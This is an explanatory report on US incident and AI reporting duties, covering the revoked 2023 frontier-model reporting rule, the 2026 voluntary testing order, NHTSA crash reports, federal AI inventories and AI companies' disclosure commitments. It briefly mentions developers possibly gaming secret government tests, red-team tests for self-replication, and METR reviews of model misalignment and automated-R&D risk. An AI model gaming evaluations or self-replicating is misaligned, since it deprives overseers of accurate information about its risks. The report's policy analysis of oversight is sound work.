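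CISA said it needed the time to narrow the rule and align it with other requirements, as business groups had asked. The draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. A government council had already counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies, so a hospital or bank might have to fill in several forms while trying to restore its systems. The complaint about duplication is serious, but it mainly supports creating a single shared form. The act already allows for that by excusing a company from reporting to CISA if it files a substantially similar report with another agency, provided that agency and CISA have an agreement to share it. CISA also needs prompt reports to warn other companies about an attack.

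The act also addresses companies' fear of exposure by exempting their reports from public-records requests and barring regulators from punishing a company based on what it files. This should make companies more honest, but as with other confidential reports, few outsiders notice a delay.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits when they voluntarily share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with each other or the government. Some civil liberties groups opposed it because personal data could reach the intelligence agencies along with the technical details. Its defenders pointed out that companies must first remove personal information they know to be irrelevant.

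The act had a ten-year sunset clause and lapsed on September 30, 2025. Industry and the administration wanted it renewed, and members of both parties sponsored bills to renew it. But Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, opposed a simple extension because he wanted new limits on CISA's involvement with online speech. The government shut down the day after the act lapsed, with the question still unsettled. In November, Congress passed a spending law that revived the act until January 30, 2026, and a later spending law extended it to September 30, 2026.

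Fung and colleagues' theory would not have predicted this lapse, since the act had both organised users and companies that were glad to share. But the sunset clause mattered more, because it let one senator hold out for something else he wanted. Every short extension sets a date on which another senator can do the same.

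## What happened to the first federal reporting duty for AI developers?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report on the most powerful AI models they were building. The order relied on a Korean War statute that expires unless Congress renews it, and Commerce never finished the rule that would have put the reports on a regular schedule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Sixteen months later, worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws, he set up a voluntary process for the same companies to show their models to the government.

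### What the order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this meant a large general-purpose model that could perform tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if the company had added safeguards to stop users from doing this.

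A model's abilities are hard to know before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) until Commerce chose a different test (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in under 12 days.

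Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and how the weights were kept secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued testing guidance, this covered only tests the company had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

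This was a capability disclosure, made to the government in confidence. Section 4.2 did not specifically require incident reports.

### The rule that Commerce did not finish

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. In September it proposed a rule to replace the survey with quarterly reports.

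Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would have emailed BIS each quarter if it planned to train a model above the threshold or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped this work would have had to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

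The rule would have required little work from AI developers. BIS thought it would apply to between zero and 15 companies, since the threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Even so, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it could stifle innovation and threaten confidential business information.

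BIS probably just ran out of time. It had taken more than ten months to publish the proposal, and public comments closed on October 11, 2024, which left 101 days before the next inauguration to answer them and get the final rule through White House review. The rule was still a draft in mid-November, according to the legislation tracker AGORA's entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By then Trump, who had promised to repeal the order, had won the election.

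### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and explained why in a second order three days later. According to the second order (Federal Register, 2025), existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It did not mention the reports. Biden's order had also covered discrimination and job losses, which were much more divisive subjects than reporting, and the reporting duty was revoked along with the other provisions, as the FCC's breach rule had been in 2017.

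The revocation immediately ended the instruction for Commerce to require reports, and the proposed rule went no further. It did not automatically cancel everything else agencies had done under the order. The second order told officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. For example, two White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI remained in place while the budget office revised them.

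OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed, independently of section 4.2, to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for any public reporting. The statute used to require the reports also remained in force, so a later president could order another survey.

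The public knows very little about what companies had reported by then. BIS confirmed that it had collected answers to its survey, but it did not name the companies or describe their answers. The law forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government learned anything useful from the reports, and they lost no access to information when the reports ended.

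### Could a defence statute support permanent reports?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software increasingly rely on AI, so the government needs to know who is building advanced models and whether those models are reliable and secure. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities because enemies might use them, and the defence industry would have to prepare.

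The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Asking who is training large models, and how they protect them, is much like an ordinary industry study. Asking whether a model can copy itself is closer to public safety regulation, though the act's definition of national defence does include homeland security. The act also uses the word "studies", which normally end, while the quarterly reports had no end date. Commerce dealt with this by calling the reports an "ongoing assessment".

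Critics objected to using the act at all. Americans for Prosperity Foundation called it an inappropriate use of emergency powers, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that worries about broad "societal harms" lay behind the order. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) listed the act among the most promising existing powers, but said a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

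No court ruled on the question before the revocation. It came up again in 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Lawfare, a site on national security law, explained that Biden had used only the power to gather information, whereas Hegseth probably meant the far stronger power to compel companies to act. It argued that Biden's precedent makes it harder to claim that the act doesn't cover AI, but doesn't make every demand lawful. Judging by the act's text alone, occasional surveys look fairly safe legally, but a permanent duty to report every dangerous capability looks more doubtful.

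Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, and Congress did not revive it until November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and section 705 is not one of them. If the quarterly rule had been in force, it would have had no legal authority behind it on October 15, 2025, one of its four yearly filing dates. In December Congress extended the act again, but only to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

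### Would a finished rule have lasted longer?

A final rule would have stayed in force after Trump revoked the order. Commerce had also based the proposal on the statute itself and on a 2012 order that Trump left in place, so repealing the rule would normally have required a new rulemaking.

But the new administration had quicker options. Any final rule issued after the September proposal would have fallen within the lookback period of the Congressional Review Act, which Congress used heavily in 2025. A vote against the rule would have been worse than never finishing it, because AI developers would still have had no duty to report and Commerce would have been barred from issuing a similar rule later.

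Officials could also have left the rule in place and stopped using it. Trump's second order told agencies to grant every available exemption from any measure they could not cancel immediately. The detailed reports were to be answers to questions from BIS, so the bureau could have reduced them to a short email each quarter by asking very little.

Even an unused rule might have been valuable. By spring 2026 the administration wanted to know much more about advanced models. It could have immediately started enforcing a rule that was already on the books, but there was none, so it had to negotiate a new arrangement.

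### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, in response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos that had proved very good at finding security flaws. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence with Trump, secured a shorter testing period and kept the scheme voluntary, while others pushed to make it mandatory. An earlier outline had given the government 90 days to assess a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

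The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), differs from section 4.2 in legal force and in other ways.

| | Section 4.2 (2023) | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| What does the government get? | Plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model |
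| When? | From the planning stage | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Which dangers? | Several, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |

Access has an advantage over a written report because officials can run their own tests. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if a major developer declines to join, the threshold is too narrow or the review is too short.

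The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. That does not rule out a duty to report, which is a much lighter requirement. A separate order aimed at state AI laws, reproduced in vLex's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard.

### A secret framework and a public pledge

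Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The White House said the framework was finished on time but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 officials discussed it privately with more than ten companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the framework covers only closed models, leaving out those whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap because a company can change or withdraw a closed model that people misuse, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

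The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order classifies only the process for testing and designating models, not the terms on which companies take part. There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could help developers game them or show attackers what to look for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argued in a coalition letter that Congress needed the full framework while it was considering its own AI rules.

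Companies may also have less choice than "voluntary" implies. Gao reports that in mid-June BIS, the bureau that had run the 2024 survey, used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, with officials approving each one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. This pressure can get information to officials quickly, but it gives the public no right to see that information and does not require future governments to keep asking for it.

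In late September the White House announced a broader agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee at each company. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

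The companies have since agreed to some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold their first board reviews by then. The timetable is the only item on the list that they have to announce. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the list does not commit the companies to publishing the auditors' findings.

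## Which AI reporting duties have survived a change of administration?

The reporting duty for AI developers ended on the day the White House changed party, but two other federal AI reporting duties remain in force. Companies must report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help steer, and federal agencies must publish lists of the ways they use AI. The crash reports began under Biden and the lists during Trump's first term, so both duties have survived a change of party.

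### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance systems. The agency had no other reliable way to learn of these crashes promptly. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, carmakers' existing reports came only quarterly, covered deaths and injuries only if someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automation.

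NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) without writing a rule, using its power under federal vehicle safety law to order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy, currently 106 carmakers, suppliers and operators. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But no statute requires NHTSA to collect these reports, so the duty's legal basis is fairly weak. NHTSA has amended the order three times, each time with its chief counsel's signature and without a formal rulemaking.

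The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout. A crash can be reportable if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before impact. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, and even an unverified news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice.

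### The June 2025 amendment

In December 2024 Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping an NHTSA crash-reporting order that Tesla opposed. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed its terms from June 16, 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the order's basic structure survived but that some obligations became much lighter. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, but complained that the new version dropped some reports and did little about crashes that companies miss.

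The table compares NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| | Before | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within one day if involved in the crash | Within five days if struck |
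| Air bag goes off, with none of the above | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 | Within five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Any other crash, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly, if damage should exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
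| Nothing new in a month | Company files a form confirming this | No filing |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless others have materially different information |
| Later information | Any material change | Material changes to nine listed items |
| What a company may ask to redact | Hardware and software versions, whether the system was operating in its intended conditions, the written account | The name of the system's version, and the same two other items |

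Suppose a car rolls into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Nobody is hurt, and the repair is expected to cost $600. Before the amendment, the operator had to report this crash by the 15th of the following month, but now it doesn't have to report it at all. The operator would still have to report the crash if the repair were expected to cost $1,500, or if the robotaxi had rolled into the other car and caused the same $600 of damage. If a passenger went to hospital, the operator would now have five days to report the crash instead of one.

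NHTSA says it wanted to filter out crashes in which someone else hit a stationary vehicle, because minor bumps rarely lead to an investigation. But the exemption also lets an operator leave out a crash in which its robotaxi brakes for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind, if the damage is small. A safety regulator should want to know about unnecessary braking. NHTSA would still hear about the more serious cases, and it also reads complaints and news reports.

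The longer deadline for serious crashes is easier to defend. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. The agency also says most companies contact it directly after a particularly serious crash.

Dropping the monthly confirmation probably did more harm than the small burden of filing it suggests. A missing incident report looks the same as a month without incidents. The confirmation partly solved this problem by requiring every company to file something each month, so NHTSA could tell a company with nothing new to report from one that had stopped filing. It covered only the monthly reports and updates.

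### What the reports can and cannot show

NHTSA publishes the data every month in files that anyone can download. The files give the company, the model, the month, the road conditions and the company's account of what happened. According to the download page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA removes personal information, the exact date and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. The agency also withholds anything a company has properly claimed as confidential until the chief counsel rules on the claim.

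The first release, in 2022, covered about nine months and included 367 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas, and 130 with automated driving (WHDH, *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts*). In an NHTSA presentation, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a highly or fully automated system had been on. NHTSA now expects companies to report about 5,425 automated-driving crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year. The automated-driving figure is more than three times Espeland's four-year total, so NHTSA is assuming that robotaxi fleets will grow very quickly.

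These numbers don't show which company's vehicles are safest, because the order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. A company whose cars send back detailed data also learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, which may partly explain Tesla's large share. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, still considers the database a key resource. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes it as the only national source of data on self-driving crashes. Waymo provides its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its vehicles' crash rate.

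Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise show how much the order depends on what companies happen to find out. Federal crash investigators found that Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed the data collection to send crash data (Consumer Reports, 2026). Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the investigators called.

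Consumer Reports wants every company that has the technology to monitor its vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that "notice" of a crash already includes information from any source. That doesn't really answer the objection, because Ford had received none. Under the current wording, a carmaker that builds a better crash-detection system has to report more crashes, which makes its published numbers look worse.

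### The argument over renewal in 2026

Each version of the order expires three years after its date. The White House budget office must also approve the form. It had last done so on March 6, 2023, for three years, and NHTSA did not publish its request to renew until March 4, 2026. In March NHTSA requested an "extension" of a current approval, but NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on May 26, requested a "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. If so, a company that failed to file might have escaped a penalty, because no statute itself requires these reports. NHTSA's public files nevertheless run to May 15, so companies kept filing reports.

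NHTSA received fourteen comments on the renewal, and most supported it. The main opposition came from the carmakers' trade association, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which objected to keeping the order in its current form and asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems. It pointed out that about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a common form of Level 2 assistance, so an order written for a new technology will soon cover most of the market. It argued that NHTSA should impose a duty of that size only through a rulemaking with public comment.

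The association also said NHTSA underestimates the cost. NHTSA allows two hours for each report, which comes to 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year for the whole industry, down from 31,319 hours under the old terms. But companies also have to examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable. They submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older NHTSA reporting scheme between 2018 and 2022, and any similar claim might now involve driver assistance. The criticism is fair, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would average roughly $230,000 a year for each company on the list, and the large carmakers would bear most of it.

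NHTSA left the order unchanged. It refused to drop Level 2 driver-assistance systems because reports on them had informed numerous investigations. It also refused to count only crashes within five seconds of the system being on, saying the longer period allows for confusion when control passes between the car and the driver. Some safety advocates and researchers wanted the order to require reports of near misses or mileage, or independent checks of the data. NHTSA rejected these requests too, saying they would increase the burden or change the order's purpose.

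Despite the industry's objection, the association said it would support a national database if the law prohibited states and cities from requiring separate reports. NHTSA wants federal standards to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and says consistent federal reporting helps. Like the food makers who came to support a federal nutrition label, carmakers may prefer one national report to many local ones.

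### Lists of the government's own AI

In December 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on the government's use of AI. It required most agencies to list their uses of AI every year, share the lists with one another and publish them. The order did not cover defence and national security systems, AI built into common commercial products, or research on AI. Agencies could also keep sensitive uses off the public list.

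Biden left the order in place, and Congress then required the inventories by law. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, sponsored the Advancing American AI Act, which passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. It requires the White House budget office to make agencies keep and publish the inventories, but only for five years, so the requirement expires in early 2028.

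The White House budget office decides what federal agencies must include in their yearly AI inventories. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies to identify uses that could affect people's rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. The new memo merged the two risk categories into one, called "high-impact" AI, and kept the inventory requirement.

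The government's combined inventory listed about 710 AI uses in 2023. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 when it came out that December, and 2,133 after late additions. Some of this growth reflects better reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that uses at eleven agencies nearly doubled over the same period, from 571 to 1,110.

Agencies' early lists of AI uses were poor. Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2022 that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not published a list. In December 2023 the GAO found that 15 of 20 agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate information. It later found that one of the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list was not AI. Agencies face no fine for these mistakes, and outsiders can rarely tell that a use is missing.

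The lists can still reveal things an agency has not announced elsewhere. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that Homeland Security's latest inventory named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration agents use to identify people in the field. The department published this information under an administration that strongly supports immigration enforcement, much as the Pentagon published its Yemen casualty figures because a statute required them.

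### Why these two lasted

A light reporting burden does little to explain which duties survive. The quarterly reports proposed for AI developers would have taken roughly a quarter of the hours that NHTSA estimates for the crash reports, but the proposal never took effect.

Support in both parties better explains why the inventories survived. Trump had ordered them himself, and Congress had since required them by statute. Agencies do the reporting, so the inventories cost AI companies almost nothing and no industry had a strong reason to lobby against them. The crash reports had none of these advantages. They began under Biden, rested on an order that NHTSA could withdraw, and exposed individual companies to bad publicity. NHTSA decided to keep them even though Tesla had a great deal at stake and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was one of the president's closest allies at the time.

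The crash reports had a regulator that used them. NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls, and without the reports it would need another way to learn about crashes. The Commerce bureau that surveyed AI developers had no comparable power over the safety of their models. An existing regulator is not enough, though, since the EPA is trying to end its own greenhouse gas reports. It has been repealing the rules that might use the data, whereas NHTSA still has to find unsafe cars. Organised groups outside NHTSA also read the crash reports, including insurers, consumer advocates and state transport departments, as Fung and colleagues would expect of a duty that lasts.

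It probably also helped that both duties were separate from Biden's order on AI, so nobody had to defend crash reports or inventories as part of a larger fight over AI policy.

Two surviving duties are too few to tell these explanations apart, and both will lapse soon unless they are renewed or replaced. NHTSA's current crash-reporting order expires in April 2028, a few months after the inventory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act. NHTSA plans to replace its order with a permanent rule, which a later administration could repeal only through another rulemaking, but it had not proposed that rule as of May 2026.

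## How well have AI companies kept their voluntary disclosure promises?

No US federal law requires an AI company to publish a system card. Companies publish them largely because they promised the White House in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments in 2024, that they would. They have been slower and much less thorough in reporting what could go wrong with their models than in telling the public what the models can do, which they have done well.

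### What the companies signed

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the commitments were about conduct, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. The main disclosure promise, according to DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), was to publish reports on each system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that nobody had said who would hold the companies to the commitments.

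Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Nine had already signed the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

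The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the promise to report capabilities and limitations. It also commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, setting out how much risk the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model approached that level. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

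Neither text sets a deadline for reporting on a new model. Both cover only the most advanced models, which they define loosely. The July 2023 commitments applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", but "current" could mean either July 2023 or the day of a model's release.

There was already reason to doubt such promises before the Seoul summit. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

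### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and published a model card 22 days later. The first version was only a few pages long and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google justified this by calling the March release experimental, but people could use the model, and neither set of commitments makes an exception for experimental releases. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

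OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That claim is defensible if "frontier" means the best models of April 2025, since OpenAI had stronger models than GPT-4.1 by then. It is harder to reconcile with the July 2023 commitments if their "current" frontier means the frontier of July 2023, because they give GPT-4 as an example and OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1 as a better model. In May, OpenAI published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page.

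xAI took longer than Google. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card on August 20, six weeks later.

A card that arrives weeks late still has some value, particularly to researchers, but by then people have been using the model for weeks and most journalists have already written about it. The delays are part of a wider gap in risk disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of 13 developers published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Developers have less incentive to publish risk results, which can be used in lawsuits against them, than capability scores, which help to sell the model.

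Google published a model card alongside Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The criticism may have prompted this, but so may the EU rules on documenting models, which took effect that August.

### How much can outsiders check?

The most thorough audit of the 2023 commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

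All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but even OpenAI fell short on two of the seven questions about public reporting. It did not adequately describe its model's limitations or suitable uses. Eleven companies published no adequate evidence that they were protecting their model weights.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment to publish reports required public evidence. Some companies also have good reason to keep their security measures private. The 53% average also reflects some generous scoring. Half the companies met the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images only because they had no models that produced either.

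The vague wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. One commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams, which almost any company could say it had done. Two researchers scored every answer separately and initially agreed on only 76% of them.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

A company decides what its safety framework covers, so it can change what it reports by editing the framework. In April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of dangers its framework tracks. Its earlier system cards had rated models on persuasion, but later ones were no longer required to do so. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, though it promised to say so publicly.

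Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to judge. The company withdrew a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, but it also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, so the public now learns more about the company.

Both revisions are compatible with the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach as long as they publicly explain why. This makes some sense, because companies writing frameworks in 2024 could not anticipate the models of 2026. But this flexibility also lets a company weaken almost any part of its framework without violating the commitments.

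Mistral and xAI also promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but when Wan and colleagues scored the companies in 2025, they found that neither had disclosed thresholds that met the study's standard. xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025 and said that a final version would follow within three months, but it did not publish that version until August.

### What the Transparency Index measures

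The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, is the longest-running record of what AI companies disclose. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. In 2025, 34 questions covered what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 covered the model and its release; and 36 covered how people use it and what effects that has. Two researchers score each answer separately, and the company can then reply or publish more information. In 2025, this stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

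| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Questions | Who gathered the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Only 9 unchanged | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |

The 21-point increase in 2024 came mostly from greater disclosure rather than a change in which developers were scored, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. The researchers had started asking companies to fill in a report themselves, and companies responded by publishing information they had previously kept private.

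Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in the companies covered. The average for the nine companies that appeared in both editions fell only six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because the questions became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a loose description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Nobody appears to have scored the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 questions, which would show how much of the fall came from stricter questions and how much from companies disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria, but the averages do not really support the decline claimed in its title.

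The evidence of a decline is stronger for particular companies. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's fell by 37 points, while IBM and Writer improved under the same stricter questions. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, had disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report when approached also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

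Many of the index's questions concern things that no company promised to reveal, such as how much water it used to train a model, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, publishes a newer index in which outside experts grade the leading developers. No company got higher than a C+ in its December 2025 edition. But these grades cover how safely a company behaves as well as how much it discloses, so they can't be used to extend the older series.

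### Outside evaluators move in

Some companies have also disclosed far more than they promised. IBM revealed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, and Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks of using AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

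In October, Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), cannot veto publication.

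Giving up the veto was a real concession. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers of such a review could not know whether a company had blocked others.

METR published its first major findings under the new terms on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing this unfavorable finding.

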